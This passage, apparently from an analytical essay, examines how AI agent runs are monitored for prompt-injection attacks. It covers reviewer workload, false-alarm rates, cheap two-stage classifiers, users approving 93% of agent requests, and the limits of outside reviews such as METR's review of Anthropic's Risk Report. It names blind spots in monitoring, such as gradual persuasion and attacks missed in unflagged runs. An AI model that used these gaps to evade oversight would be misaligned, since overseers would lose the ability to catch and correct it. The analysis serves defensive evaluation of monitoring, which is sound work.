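At 1%, the operator would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. With both improvements, one person could do the work in about a morning. The last row is optimistic, because a stricter first stage misses more attacks and leaves false alarms that are harder to dismiss. Five minutes may also be too short to recognize gradual persuasion, since the reviewer would have to compare pages, prices and instructions from the whole run.

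Automated review is much cheaper. If each run contains 50,000 tokens, a second model that rereads the 10,000 flagged runs processes 500 million tokens a day, 1% of the total for all runs. The first stage must still check every run, but a probe that reuses the model's activations adds very little computation. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation in total for its two-stage system, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

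Another option is to let users review the alarms, as ChatGPT does when it asks for confirmation. This spreads the work over many people, but each user sees mostly false alarms. Claude Code users approve 93% of its requests, so they would probably approve many real attacks too.

Even if the monitor caught all ten attacks, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001% per trajectory for half of its alarms to be real. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, an operator would need about 300,000 independent benign trajectories with no false alarms. Academic test sets are far smaller, so only a company with a large service could collect the evidence.

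### What traffic and outside reviews leave out

To find attacks that the monitor missed, an operator could check a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm. But even if a million runs contained ten attacks and the monitor missed all of them, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 runs on average to find one, and they might not recognize it. Operators can instead plant their own attacks, as OpenAI does with its automated attacker, but this only measures how well the monitor detects attacks the operator thought of.

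Outsiders have even less information. OpenAI's two posts give no detection or false-alarm rates from real traffic. Anthropic publishes more, but it chose the samples and most of the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its staff's use of its models, which includes evaluations of the automated reviews, but the public version of the report is redacted.

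The evaluation group METR read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the danger from models that pursue harmful aims of their own, so it gives no detection rate for manipulation by outsiders. However, the terms of METR's review show how limited an outside check can be.

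Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions didn't change while Anthropic was checking the text. METR expects different terms for future work.
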